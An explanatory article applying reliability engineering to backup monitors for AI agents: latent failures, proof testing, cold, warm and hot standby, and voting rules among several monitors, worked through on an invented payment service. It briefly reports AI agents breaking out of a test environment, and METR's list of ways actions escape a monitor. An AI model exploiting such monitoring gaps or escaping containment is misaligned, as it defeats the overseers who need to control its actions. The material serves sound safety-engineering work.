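# The reliability of backup monitors that act only when something fails in AI systems

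## What a backup monitor is

A backup monitor is a check on an AI system that should act when another safeguard has failed. Companies increasingly run AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to work through long tasks with little supervision. Nobody can read every step an agent takes, so companies use automated monitors to check them. These monitors fail too, and there is often a further safeguard behind them, such as a second model or an on-call engineer. On an ordinary day these further safeguards do little or nothing, which raises the question of whether they will work when they are needed. Engineers of aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear power stations have long faced this question, and reliability engineering, the study of how and how often equipment fails, has terms and some calculations for it. AI companies have had their own reason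 to ask it since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### Primary and backup monitors

The Indian Express explains monitoring an agent as watching what it does while it acts, not just checking the finished result. The term also covers review after the fact. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* uses "monitors" for separate AI models that go through transcripts of what agents have already done and flag anything suspicious for human reviewers. By contrast, the "auto-review" mode in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has another model check each tool call that needs elevated permissions before the call runs. The mode then blocks a risky call or asks the user to confirm it, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

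The *primary monitor* is the check that normally does this watching. The *backup monitor* is a check, automated or human, that should act when the primary monitor or some other safeguard fails. OpenAI, for example, has monitors that read a model's written reasoning along with its actions, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. The staff can end the experiment, and they should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. As a backup, OpenAI plans a mechanism that terminates an evaluation only if the paged staff do not respond within a short time.

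A system can have two layers without one being a backup for the other. Microsoft runs a content filter on its Azure OpenAI service and also monitors customers' behaviour for signs of misuse. The misuse monitoring considers, among other things, how often harmful content appears in a customer's prompts and how severe it is. This is a different job from filtering, and the description of the monitoring does not suggest that it would start blocking content if the filter failed.

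### Demands and latent failures

A *demand* is an occasion on which the backup is needed. The term comes from industrial safety, though the main standard for process plants (IEC 61511) never formally defines it. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, take it to mean a predefined state or event that requires a response from the safety function. Their example is a drum that collects gas on its way to a flare. When the pressure in the drum reaches a set point, which they assume happens two to five times a year, an automatic valve should open. If the valve stays shut, the pressure climbs a little further and a purely mechanical element should open instead. Each rise to the set point is a demand on the valve, but the mechanical element faces a demand only when the valve has failed.

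A demand on OpenAI's planned termination mechanism occurs when nobody responds to a severe alert, while a demand on a second monitor that should take over from the first occurs when the first has an outage.

The standard sorts safety functions by how often demands arrive. In low-demand mode, demands arrive no more than once a year, and in high-demand mode, more often than that. In continuous mode, the function keeps the process safe as part of normal operation. A primary monitor that must approve every action roughly fits this last mode.

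A low-demand safeguard can break without anyone noticing. The US aviation regulator's rule *System Safety Assessments* (FAA, 2024) defines *latent failures* as failures "that are not detected or annunciated when they occur". Suppose that a backup monitor reads the agents' activity log with an access key, and the key expires. The backup can no longer read the log, but the primary monitor and the agents keep running, and no screen looks different. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, make the same point about industrial systems: a failed safety system is not hazardous unless a demand occurs.

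The danger therefore arises when a backup monitor fails unnoticed and the primary then fails too. The FAA found that its earlier regulations allowed it to certify an aeroplane with a similar weakness, in which a latent failure and one further failure could together cause a catastrophic accident. Manufacturers must now limit the likelihood of a catastrophe caused by two failures when either could stay latent for more than one flight.

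A backup can fail while it waits or when it is called on. *Use of a Monte Carlo algorithm to establish an improved method*, a Virginia Tech study of standby safety equipment in nuclear plants, separates failures caused by standing by from failures caused by the stress of starting up on demand. Failure statistics from Idaho National Laboratory cover both pumps that fail to start and pumps that start and then fail to run. Similarly, a backup monitor's model could fail to load, or it could load and then fail under the full volume of the agents' traffic. The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the backup does not work when it is needed, whatever the reason.

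### Cold, warm and hot standby

Backups differ in how much they do while they wait. arc42, a reference site for software architects, distinguishes three levels of readiness. A *hot* standby processes the same inputs as the working unit in parallel and can take over within milliseconds. A *warm* standby receives periodic updates and takes seconds to take over. A *cold* standby stays off and takes minutes. According to QNX's *Cold, warm, and hot standby*, this is because someone or something must notice the failure, load the replacement program, initialise it and bring it into service.

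An AI service could keep its backup monitor cold, warm or hot. A cold backup's model files are in storage and not running. A warm backup is loaded in memory and receives a copy of the agents' recent history every few minutes, but gives no verdicts. A hot backup scores every action that the primary monitor scores, but the service ignores its scores until the primary goes down. The obvious reason to prefer a warm or cold backup is that a hot one costs about as much to run as a second primary monitor.

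All three differ from *load-sharing*, in which two or more units divide the normal work and each takes on more if another fails.

Reliability textbooks distinguish hot, warm and cold units slightly differently, by the load each bears while waiting, and give each type a failure rate. In lecture notes from Tomsk Polytechnic University (2025), a hot unit bears the same load as the working one, a warm unit bears a lighter load, and a cold unit bears none. The notes assume that a cold unit's failure rate in reserve is zero. PTC's *Cold Standby System*, a help page for an engineering software package, makes the same assumption. The companion page, PTC's *Warm Standby System*, lets a warm unit fail while it waits, though generally much less often than in operation. ReliaSoft's *Determining the Reliability of a System with Standby Redundancy* is more general and gives every standby unit two failure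 distributions, one for waiting and one for working.

Treating an idle unit's failure rate as zero is a reasonable simplification for a part that wears out only in use. For a backup monitor, it assumes away the possibility in doubt, which is that the monitor fails while switched off. Software does not wear out, but it can stop working when keys expire, log formats change or somebody reassigns the hardware. A monitor that is switched off is arguably more exposed to these changes than a running one, which would throw an error on the day of the change. The textbook ordering, in which cooler standby units fail less, may well be reversed for software.

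### Sensing rarely and acting rarely

*What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, a guide from the industrial controls maker Omron, explains that a safety function in demand mode has no influence on the equipment until a demand occurs. This description fits both smoke detectors and spare generators, and people say that both "act only on failure", but they differ in what they do before then. A smoke detector senses constantly, sampling the air all day and sounding its horn perhaps once in several years, while a spare generator does nothing until the power fails and something starts it.

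The difference affects how the owner might learn of a fault. A device that senses all the time produces readings, and a reading that freezes or drifts can reveal a fault. A generator produces no evidence of its condition between starts. Even the smoke detector has an idle part, since its horn is silent for years. In the flare example, the pressure transmitter reads constantly while the valve sits shut. Lundteigen and colleagues give the transmitter one undetected dangerous failure per million hours, the logic unit 0.1 and the valve three. These figures are hypothetical, though the paper describes them as not far from handbook data. At those rates, the valve, which moves only on demand, accounts for nearly three quarters of these failures.

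*Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* defines a standby system as including a sensing subsystem that detects when the active unit fails and a switching subsystem that brings in the idle one. Some part of every such system must therefore be running before the failure occurs. The common oversight mechanisms differ in whether that part is the backup itself.

An emergency stop is in the same category as the generator. OpenAI is developing tools to halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or task, and these tools do nothing until a responder uses them. Even a capable, wide-awake on-call engineer is in this category, because the engineer isn't watching the agents and learns of a problem only when paged, so whatever sends the page has to detect the problem.

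A second classifier (a model that sorts content or actions into harmful and harmless) works like a smoke detector if it scores every action alongside the first classifier, and like a generator if the service starts it only when the first one goes down. The software may be identical in both cases.

The second-stage reviewer fits neither description well. On Azure OpenAI, Microsoft employees may assess content that the automated system has flagged and then confirm or correct its classification. Reviewers who do this regularly stay in practice, so there is less reason to doubt that they can still do it. But they see only what the first stage flags, so they never see what it misses. If the first stage stops working altogether, their queue empties, which looks the same to them as a quiet day. This kind of review corrects false alarms, but it is a backup against the first stage's misses only if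 reviewers also read a sample of what the first stage did not flag.

### Two failures that a backup may cover

"Something fails" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the AI system misbehaves and the primary monitor, though running normally, lets the action through, or that the primary monitor stops working while the AI system does nothing wrong.

METR, an AI safety research organisation, has described a basic monitor in which one AI system reviews each action an agent proposes. If an action looks harmful, the monitor pauses the run and sends the action to a human. The Indian Express reports the weak points METR found in this design. An action may never reach the monitor, which amounts to an outage for that action. The others are misses, in which the action falls outside the monitor's criteria, the action evades detection, or a human reviewer wrongly clears it.

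Outages and misses need different backups. In an outage, the monitor stops returning verdicts, which a simple timer can detect. Even a cold standby can cover outages, given a few minutes to start. A timer can't detect a miss, because a wrong verdict of "harmless" looks exactly like a right one. To catch it, another check has to examine the agent's actions independently, either at the time or in the records afterwards. A cold standby that starts only when the primary stops returning verdicts will stay off through every miss. The mechanical element on the flare drum doesn't have this limitation because it responds to the pressure itself, so it opens whether the valve has jammed, lost power or received a false reading from its transmitter.

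Outages are also much easier to count than harmful actions the monitor let through. A company can look up how often its monitor went down last year, but it only knows about the missed actions that something else later revealed.

### A running example

The arithmetic here uses an invented service whose AI agents handle invoices and payments for small businesses. None of the figures comes from a real company. The service's primary monitor is a model that reads every action before it runs. This monitor goes down six times a year, or about once every nine weeks, and a backup monitor should take over during each outage. The backup fails silently at a rate of 0.01 a week, which means that in any week when it still works, it has about a one in a hundred chance of breaking without anybody noticing. On average, it lasts about two years. That failure rate is pessimistic by industrial standards, at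 some fifteen times the combined rate for the transmitter, logic unit and valve on the flare drum, but it is much harder to tell whether it is pessimistic for software.

Six demands a year put the backup in high-demand mode. There the standard permits two measures, the probability of failure on demand and the average probability of failure per hour, and Lundteigen and colleagues point out that it offers no guidance on which to choose. The probability of failure on demand suits the example better, because it separates how often the service needs its backup from whether the backup works. With a single layer of protection, the paper obtains the rate of hazardous events by multiplying the demand rate by this probability. For the invented service that gives:

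unprotected outages per year = 6 × probability of failure on demand

An unprotected outage can lead to an accident only if an agent attempts something harmful during it and the service *fails open*, meaning that actions go ahead when no monitor responds. A service that *fails closed* blocks them instead, which delays its customers' payments.

The service would have no unprotected outages if the backup always worked, and six a year if the backup had broken and nobody ever found out. The actual number depends on how long the backup stays broken as well as on its failure rate of 0.01 a week, because a backup that breaks once in two years may stay broken for an hour or permanently. An outage would reveal that the backup was broken, provided that somebody checked afterwards whether it had taken over.

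## How an idle backup fails unnoticed, and what testing does about it

How long a broken backup stays broken depends mostly on how often somebody tests it. Engineers use the term *proof test* for a test that reveals hidden failures in an idle safeguard. For the invented payment service, staff might cut off the primary monitor in a copy of the system and check whether the backup takes over. If it doesn't, they repair it so that it is working when the next test interval starts.

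### From a failure rate to a probability of failure on demand

Suppose that the backup fails silently at a constant rate r. In any short stretch of time, a working backup then has the same small chance of breaking, however long it has already lasted. Divide a period t into n equal steps. The backup survives each step with probability 1 − rt/n, and survives all of them with probability (1 − rt/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the steps get shorter, this product approaches exp(−rt), where exp is the exponential function. The chance that the backup is broken at time t after its last successful test is therefore:

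chance of being broken at time t = 1 − exp(−rt)

At the example's rate of 0.01 a week, this comes to 3.9% after four weeks, 41% after a year and 79% after three years.

The primary monitor can go down at any point between two tests, sometimes the day after one and sometimes the day before the next. The probability of failure on demand is therefore the average of this chance over the whole test interval T:

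average = 1 − (1 − exp(−rT)) / rT

When rT is small, the chance that the backup is broken rises almost linearly from zero to rT between tests, so it averages about rT/2. With a test every four weeks, that is 0.01 × 4 / 2, or 2%.

| Test interval | rT/2 | Exact average | Unprotected outages a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.03 |
| Four weeks | 2% | 2.0% | 0.12 |
| One year | 26% | 22% | 1.3 |
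| No test for three years | 78% | 49% | 3.0 |

The short formula gives too high a value at long intervals because it counts further failures in a backup that has already broken. The last column is the exact average multiplied by the example's six outages a year. With tests every four weeks, the service has an unprotected outage about once in eight years, while with no tests it averages three a year over the first three years.

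Multiplying in this way assumes that the two monitors fail independently, which is wrong if one cause can disable both. It also assumes that nobody learns anything from outages. If staff check after every outage whether the backup took over, and repair it at once if it didn't, each outage also serves as a test. On average, the backup then works for 100 weeks and stays broken for just under nine, until the next outage, so it is out of action about 8% of the time with no scheduled tests. But staff discover each failure through an outage with no protection, roughly once every two years. Checking after outages helps very little if a safeguard is needed only once a decade.

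### Test coverage

The calculation so far assumes that a test reveals every possible latent failure. *Test coverage* is the share of these failures that a test would reveal, and it is below 100% for most practical tests.

Suppose every four weeks staff send the backup a payment order that it should block, and check that it returns a verdict of "harmful". This test would expose an expired key, a missing model file or a crashed server, but not a fault that occurs after the backup returns its verdict. For example, the verdict might no longer reach the system that releases payments because an engineer has moved that system to a new address. To find that fault, staff have to test the whole process by having the backup try to stop a dummy payment, and they do this only once a year.

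If the four-weekly test covers a share c of the faults and the yearly check finds the rest, the short formula splits into two parts:

average ≈ c × r × 4/2 + (1 − c) × r × 52/2

With coverage of 80%, the first part is 1.6% and the second is 5.2%, for a total of 6.8% (6.5% by the exact calculation). Over three quarters of the total comes from the fifth of faults that the regular test misses. Running the regular test every week instead of every four weeks would only reduce the total to 5.6%, while raising its coverage to 95% on the original schedule would reduce it to 3.2%. If staff never did the yearly check, the backup would be broken about 15% of the time over three years, while passing nearly all its regular tests.

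Operators of process plants make the same kind of compromise with large shutdown valves. They often move a valve through a small part of its travel while the plant keeps running. This shows that the valve isn't stuck, but they don't learn whether it would close tightly until they test it fully at the next plant shutdown.

### Evidence from emergency diesel generators

US nuclear plants have diesel generators to power their safety equipment if the grid supply fails. The generators are idle nearly all year, and Idaho National Laboratory compiles their failures for the nuclear regulator. According to the latest figures, in *System Study* (Ma, 2025), the generators failed to start eight times in 3,828 attempts in 2024, or about once in 480. Since 1998 the yearly number of failed starts has ranged from four to nineteen.

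These figures come fairly close to measuring latent failure. The laboratory's earlier report on the generators, *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023), explains that the count leaves out any fault that immediately raises an alarm in the control room. Most of the remaining faults are found in tests.

Tests also account for over 95% of the attempts to start, so the figures might not predict what happens in an emergency. Ma checked this by looking at the occasions from 2003 to 2022 when a safety circuit actually lost voltage. The generators had to start 597 times and never failed, compared with the 1.3 failures expected from the general failure rate. After starting, they failed to take up the load in one of 347 attempts, compared with 1.1 expected failures. The tests therefore seem to have been a fair guide. But with no failures in 597 starts, the true rate in emergencies could still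 be as high as 0.5%, more than double the rate in the general data.

The two rates might also differ because a test comes at the end of its interval, when a silent failure has had the most time to occur. The share of tests that fail therefore estimates rT, while about half as many generators should be broken when an emergency comes at a random moment. The halving applies only to failures that build up between tests. If the strain of starting causes the failure, a generator is as likely to fail in a test as in an emergency. Nearly 600 emergency starts are far too few to distinguish an expected 1.3 failures from an expected 0.65.

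The records also suggest roughly how much a quick test would miss. Between 2013 and 2022, the plants' main emergency generators failed to start 84 times. They started but failed to take up the load or to run for the first hour 95 times, and they failed later in a run 111 times. A test that started the engine and then switched it off would have found at most 84 of these 290 failures, or 29%. This figure somewhat understates the coverage of a quick test, since some of the later failures will have begun during the run, so no earlier test could have found them. The equivalent for a backup monitor is a test that confirms the program starts but doesn't check whether it can keep up with a full day's traffic.

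Ma counts 234 of these generators, which failed to start 84 times in ten years, or about once per generator every 28 years. The invented backup, which breaks every two years, therefore breaks about 14 times as often. A plant owner can also rely on this estimate far more than a software company could rely on its own, because it is based on thousands of tests a year of similar machines.

### Time lost to testing and repair

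In 2024, an emergency generator at a US reactor was out of service for testing or maintenance about 1.4% of the time the reactor was running, according to Ma's *System Study*. In an emergency, the generator was therefore about seven times as likely to be unavailable for this reason as to fail to start.

Testing a backup monitor can have the same effect. If each test takes the backup offline for a time d, the share of time lost to testing is d/T, and the total becomes:

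average ≈ rT/2 + d/T

A longer interval increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is smallest when r/2 equals d/T², which gives a best interval of:

T = square root of (2d/r)

If a test takes an hour, or 1/168 of a week, the best interval between tests is about 1.1 weeks. The backup is then unavailable 1.1% of the time, half from tests and half from unnoticed failures. Running the one-hour test every day would be worse than running it every four weeks, because testing alone would make the backup unavailable 4.2% of the time.

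If staff could cut the test to one minute, the best interval would be about a day, and the total would fall to 0.14%. Shortening the test reduces the total much more than adjusting the schedule of a long one. Some tests need no downtime. For example, a hot standby already scores every action, so staff could add a test action to its input without interrupting it.

The formula treats an hour of testing as just as bad as an hour of unnoticed failure. This is too pessimistic, because staff know when they are running a test. They can choose a quiet hour, pause the agents until the test is finished, or abandon the test if the primary monitor fails.

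The same applies to repairs, though they can take longer. Ma found that the generators' unplanned outages between 2013 and 2022 lasted 34 hours on average, with a median of about 15 hours. Repairs of 34 hours would add only 0.2 percentage points to the invented backup's average. But a generator that fails in a real emergency is unlikely to be restored in time. The laboratory's reviewers judged that operators could not have recovered from about 14 in every 15 failures.

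### When the test itself does the damage

On 28 March 1979, the main pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The emergency pumps started automatically, and 14 seconds into the accident an operator noted that they were running. But no emergency water reached the steam generators, because a valve on each of the two emergency lines was shut. Two lights in the control room showed that the valves were shut. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The operators took eight minutes to discover the problem and open the valves.

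The valves had probably been shut for two days. A routine test of the emergency water system required staff to close them and then reopen them, and someone most likely failed to reopen them. The presidential commission on the accident could not rule out that somebody closed them later. It also concluded that the eight minutes made no significant difference to the outcome, since a relief valve that had stuck open did far more harm. Even so, the plant was violating its licence by running with those valves shut, and the emergency system could not deliver water even though its pumps worked.

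More frequent testing reduces the downtime from ordinary failures, but not from this kind of error. Suppose that each test has a probability p of leaving the backup disabled, and that the next test always reveals the mistake. The backup is then disabled for a fraction p of the time on average, whatever the interval between tests, because more frequent tests cause more mistakes but each mistake lasts a shorter time. If staff forget to reconnect the backup monitor after one test in a hundred, this adds one percentage point to the 2% average for four-weekly tests, and testing weekly would not reduce that point.

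A separate check at the end of each test that the backup is connected again reduces the risk of leaving it disconnected. Ideally, this check doesn't depend on the person who ran the test. It should also cover the backup's effect on the agents, not just whether the program is running. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps were running, but closed valves kept the water from reaching the steam generators.

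### What a failure rate means for software

A diesel engine's parts wear and corrode, so it makes sense to give it a weekly chance of failure. Software doesn't wear out, so a backup monitor's failure rate is the rate at which changes around it break it. Keys expire, log formats change, and someone editing a setting for another purpose may switch the backup off by accident. A cloud provider may let a quota (the amount of computing a customer can use) lapse, and nobody notices because the idle backup uses almost none of it. At a rate of 0.01 a week, such a change disables the backup without raising an alarm once every two years on average.

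Some of the generator failures are similar. Ma names component faults and human errors as the most likely causes, and attributes the human errors mainly to maintenance and operating procedures. The report's categories include settings that have drifted, missed steps in a test procedure, and an engine that fails because its fuel tanks are empty. Empty tanks resemble a lapsed quota because the machine itself is fine but something it depends on has run out.

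The formulas use an average failure rate, but they also assume that a failure is equally likely every week. For software, that assumption can be badly wrong.

An expiry date is the simplest exception. Suppose the backup's key is valid for 90 days and staff test every 28 days. The tests on days 28, 56 and 84 pass because the key is still valid. The key expires on day 90, and the test on day 112 finds the fault, so the backup has been broken for 22 of the 112 days, or about 20% of the time. A calendar reminder to renew the key would have prevented the failure.

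Failures may also cluster around software releases. Suppose engineers release a new version of the agents' software every four weeks, and each release has a 4% chance of breaking the backup. The average failure rate is still 0.01 a week, and with four-weekly tests the formula still gives a 2% average chance that the backup is out of action. But if staff test within an hour of each release, a broken backup is out of action for at most an hour, and the average is close to zero. If they run the same number of tests but do each one the day before the next release, a broken backup is out of action for nearly four weeks, and the average is close to 4%. It therefore seems sensible to test after every change that could affect the backup, and to rely on scheduled tests only for changes that nobody at the company would know about.

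Other faults don't depend on time. A backup that can't handle the full volume of traffic has had this weakness since it was installed. It will pass a small test every month for years, then fail the first time it is really needed. Changing how often the test runs won't help, because the test doesn't cover full traffic.

Finally, a company may have trouble measuring its backup's failure rate. If a backup runs for n weeks without a failure in its tests, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. After a year of perfect tests, the invented service could rule out rates above 0.058 a week, which is nearly six times the example's rate of 0.01. It would need almost six years without a failure to show that the rate is no higher than 0.01. A company with 50 similar backups could get the same evidence in six weeks, as long as they don't all depend on the same key. No AI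 company appears to have published records of this kind, so any figure for r in a backup monitor is largely a guess.

### How reliable a backup has to be

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that rely on electronics and software. It grades them by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 to 4. Each level sets a range for the average probability of failure on demand for functions in low-demand mode, or for the number of dangerous failures per hour for those in high-demand or continuous mode.

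| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million hours |

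On the low-demand scale, the invented backup reaches SIL 1 with four-weekly tests, even if those tests have only 80% coverage and are supplemented by the yearly check. With only a yearly test, it has a 22% chance of failing when needed and doesn't qualify for any level. A daily one-minute test with full coverage would bring it into SIL 2. These comparisons are only numerical, because the standard applies its failure rates to hardware that breaks at random and deals with software mainly through requirements on how developers specify, write and check it.

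With six demands a year, the backup falls in high-demand mode, where it rates much worse. Its failure rate of 0.01 a week is about six failures per 100,000 hours, six times the most that SIL 1 allows. Testing doesn't improve this figure, because the measure is meant for functions that face demands so often that a failure does harm before a test can find it. That is too strict for the invented service. Its backup breaks about once in two years, but with tests every four weeks, staff usually repair it before the next outage, so unprotected outages occur only about once in eight years.

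MathPages' *Quantifying Latent Risk* makes a similar argument about aeroplanes. Its author, who helped to write the latest version of the aviation industry's standard on safety assessment, imagines a latent fault that arises seven times in the life of a fleet and leaves the aircraft one failure away from catastrophe. If mechanics check for the fault every ten flights, the fleet makes about 70 flights with it. If they check every 10,000 flights, the fleet makes about 70,000. The risk is a thousand times greater with the longer interval, even though the failure rate is the same.

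As MathPages describes it, the FAA's 2024 rule on a latent failure combined with one more failure sets a separate limit for each. The failure that is evident at once must be "remote", with a probability below one in 100,000 per flight hour. For the latent failure, the rate multiplied by the time between checks must be below one in 1,000. The combination must still be "extremely improbable", or about one in a billion.

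The one-in-1,000 limit applies to the last flight before a check, when the risk is highest, so it is a limit on rT. The average risk over the interval is half that. The US diesel generators fail to start about once in 480 attempts, which is about twice the limit, although a nuclear plant typically has at least two and needs only one.

The rule also requires manufacturers to list the necessary inspections for latent failures among the aeroplane's airworthiness limitations, whereas these inspections used to be left to industry practice. The guidance published with the rule, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), offers one acceptable method for the calculations and allows others, but MathPages argues that late changes left the guidance's formula for average probability incoherent. This dispute does not affect the one-in-1,000 limit, which is in the regulation itself.

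To meet the limit, the invented backup needs 0.01 × T to be below 0.001. T must then be less than a tenth of a week, so staff would have to test about every 17 hours. An outage at a payment service is less serious than an air crash, so the company might reasonably accept a looser limit. Its primary monitor would also fail the other half of the rule, since six outages a year is nearly 70 times the rate that counts as remote.

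If the company did want to meet the limit on latent failures, testing every 17 hours would be a poor way to do it, because one-hour tests would keep the backup offline 6% of the time. To keep testing every four weeks, the company would need a backup that fails silently only once in 77 years. A more realistic option is to make most failures visible. An automatic check every few minutes, with an alarm that somebody answers, might reveal 95% of faults almost as soon as they occur. The silent failure rate would then fall to 0.0005 a week, and a full test every two weeks would be just about enough.

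## Idle backups compared with shared work

A company could give a backup some of the normal work instead of leaving it idle and testing it more often. Staff would then see every day whether it was running, rather than relying on its last test. The traditional objection is that working units wear out, so an idle spare is in better condition when it is needed. Reliability engineers have formulas for both arrangements, which show that an idle spare is the better choice only if it is very likely to start.

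### An idle spare or two running monitors

Suppose a company has two identical monitors, and either could do the whole job alone. Each fails at a constant rate r when fully loaded, and nobody repairs either one during a period t.

In *parallel* redundancy, both monitors run from the start. Each has a probability exp(−rt) of lasting the whole period, so the probability that both fail is (1 − exp(−rt))². Subtracting this from one gives the chance that at least one still works at the end:

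both running = 2exp(−rt) − exp(−2rt)

Alternatively, the second monitor stays off until the first one fails. Assume for now that an idle monitor never breaks, but that the switch to it succeeds only with probability p. The first monitor may last throughout, which has a probability of exp(−rt). Otherwise it fails at some time s, the spare starts, and the spare has to last for the remaining t − s. The probability that the first monitor fails in a short interval ds around s is r × exp(−rs) × ds, and the spare then starts and lasts to the end with probability p × exp(−r(t − s)). When these are multiplied, s cancels out and leaves p × r × exp(−rt) × ds. Adding this up over the whole period gives p × rt × exp(−rt), so:

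idle spare = exp(−rt) × (1 + p × rt)

With a failure rate of 0.01 a week and a period of ten weeks, rt is 0.1.

| Arrangement | Chance that monitoring lasts ten weeks | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor, no backup | 0.9048 | 9.5% |
| Both running | 0.9909 | 0.9% |
| Idle spare that always starts | 0.9953 | 0.5% |
| Idle spare that starts nine times in ten | 0.9863 | 1.4% |

A perfect spare roughly halves the risk compared with running both monitors, but a spare that starts nine times in ten increases it by half. Setting the two formulas equal gives the value of p at which the arrangements are equally good:

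break-even p = (1 − exp(−rt)) / rt

The idle spare does better if it is more likely to start at the moment of failure than a running monitor is to have survived until then. At rt = 0.1, its chance of starting must exceed about 95%, which is the average chance, over the ten weeks, that a monitor running since the start is still working.

The formula also equals one minus the average probability of failure on demand for an untested backup. A spare that breaks silently at the same rate as a working unit therefore gives the same result as running both units. PTC's *Standby Redundancy*, another help page for the company's engineering software, also treats the two arrangements as equivalent when the standby failure rate is set to 100% of the working rate. The page ranks standby redundancy above parallel redundancy, on the usual assumption that idle units fail less often. If idle software monitors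 instead fail at twice the rate of running ones, the chance of losing all monitoring within ten weeks is 1.3%, even with a perfect switch.

### The effect of repairs

A comparison that ignores repairs favours the idle spare. When two monitors share the work, staff can notice within minutes that one has stopped and repair it while the other keeps running, but a fault in an idle spare stays hidden until the next test.

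The invented payment service has 0.12 unprotected outages a year with an idle backup tested every four weeks. Suppose it instead ran two monitors side by side, and each went down six times a year for an hour at a time. Each monitor would be down for six of the year's 8,760 hours, or 0.07% of the time. Together they would have twelve outages a year, each with a 0.07% chance of starting while the other monitor was down. The service would lose both monitors about 0.008 times a year, or about once in 120 years.

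To match this, an idle backup would have to fail on no more than about 0.07% of demands, which is within the range for SIL 3. Even with a one-minute test every day, the hypothetical backup would still fail on 0.14% of demands. So when staff can repair a running monitor within an hour, the break-even value of p rises from 95% to over 99.9%.

The "once in 120 years" figure should not be taken literally, since it assumes that the two monitors never fail for the same reason. The idle backup's figure depends on a similar assumption, and failures with a shared cause could easily matter more than the difference between the two figures.

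### Whether lighter work makes a monitor last longer

Suppose that two load-sharing units each carry half the work, and let h be a unit's failure rate at that load. Both units last the whole period with probability exp(−2ht). If one of them fails at time s, the survivor works at full load from then on, so it fails at rate r and lasts to the end with probability exp(−r(t − s)). Adding up over all values of s gives:

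load-sharing = exp(−2ht) + 2h/(2h − r) × (exp(−rt) − exp(−2ht))

If the failure rate is proportional to load, h is r/2. The two units then fail at a combined rate of r, the same as a single unit at full load, and after the first failure the remaining unit runs at full load. A system with a perfect idle spare has the same failure rates at each stage, so its reliability is the same, 0.9953 in the ten-week example. (The formula's denominator is zero when h equals r/2, but the formula approaches exp(−rt) × (1 + rt) as h approaches r/2.) If load doesn't affect the failure rate, h equals r, and the formula reduces to the one for two units running at once, which gives 0.9909.

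Most faults that disable software monitors don't depend on load. An access key expires on the same day however many actions the monitor has read, and a changed log format breaks both busy and quiet monitors. The figure of 0.9909 is therefore the better guide. Some faults do depend on load. For example, a program that fails to release memory after each request crashes when none is left, so halving its traffic would roughly double the time between crashes.

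Other load-related faults fit neither case, because they occur only above some limit. For example, the company supplying a monitor's underlying model may reject requests above a certain number per minute. Two monitors, each with its own limit, might easily handle half the traffic each. But if neither can handle all of it alone, the second fails as soon as the first does, so monitoring continues only while both work. With h equal to r, the probability that both are still working at time t is exp(−2rt), or 0.82 after ten weeks. A single monitor able to handle all the traffic would do better, with a probability of 0.90.

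A company shouldn't expect its monitors to last longer because they share the work. It will learn about faults earlier than it would with idle backups, as long as each monitor can handle all the work alone.

### Dividing the traffic or duplicating it

When two pumps share the work, each moves half the water, and it doesn't matter which half. Two monitors can share work in different ways. The company can divide the traffic, so that each action goes to one monitor, or duplicate it, so that both monitors read every action. If it duplicates the traffic, it needs a rule for when the monitors disagree. The service can block any action that at least one monitor flags (an "either flags" rule) or only actions that both flag (a "both flag" rule).

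Suppose the payment service's agents take 100,000 actions a week, ten of them harmful. Each monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones, and the monitors' errors are independent. The last column shows what happens if a monitor in daily use develops a silent fault and passes everything as harmless.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions missed a week | False alarms a week | Missed a week after a silent fault |
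|---|---|---|---|
| Primary with an idle backup | 1 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Traffic divided between two | 1 | 1,000 | 5.5 |
| Both read everything, either flags | 0.1 | 1,990 | 1 |
| Both read everything, both must flag | 1.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Three read everything, two must flag | 0.28 | 30 | 1.9 |

Under the either-flags rule, a harmful action gets through only if both monitors miss it, which has a probability of 10% × 10%, or 1%. However, this rule nearly doubles the number of false alarms. Under the both-flag rule, a harmful action gets through if either monitor misses it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, so adding a second monitor nearly doubles the misses.

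The arrangements also differ when a monitor fails silently, meaning that it keeps returning verdicts but never flags anything. An idle backup stays off because the primary still appears to be working. If two monitors divide the traffic, the faulty monitor's half goes unprotected. If both monitors read everything and either can trigger a block, the service is no worse off than with a single monitor. If both must agree to a block, one silent fault removes all protection because the faulty monitor never agrees.

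A monitor can also fail by flagging everything. The either-flags rule would then stop every payment, which staff would notice at once, while the both-flag rule would stop only the payments that the working monitor also flagged. The both-flag rule might therefore make sense where stopping the service is more dangerous than missing a bad action, as with an agent that controls a hospital's ventilation. It is hard to justify for payments because they can usually wait an hour.

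Raising an alarm only when at least two of three monitors flag a problem results in fewer misses and fewer false alarms than using a single monitor. If one monitor fails silently, the service can still raise an alarm, but only when both remaining monitors flag the problem. However, the company has to run three monitors on all its traffic.

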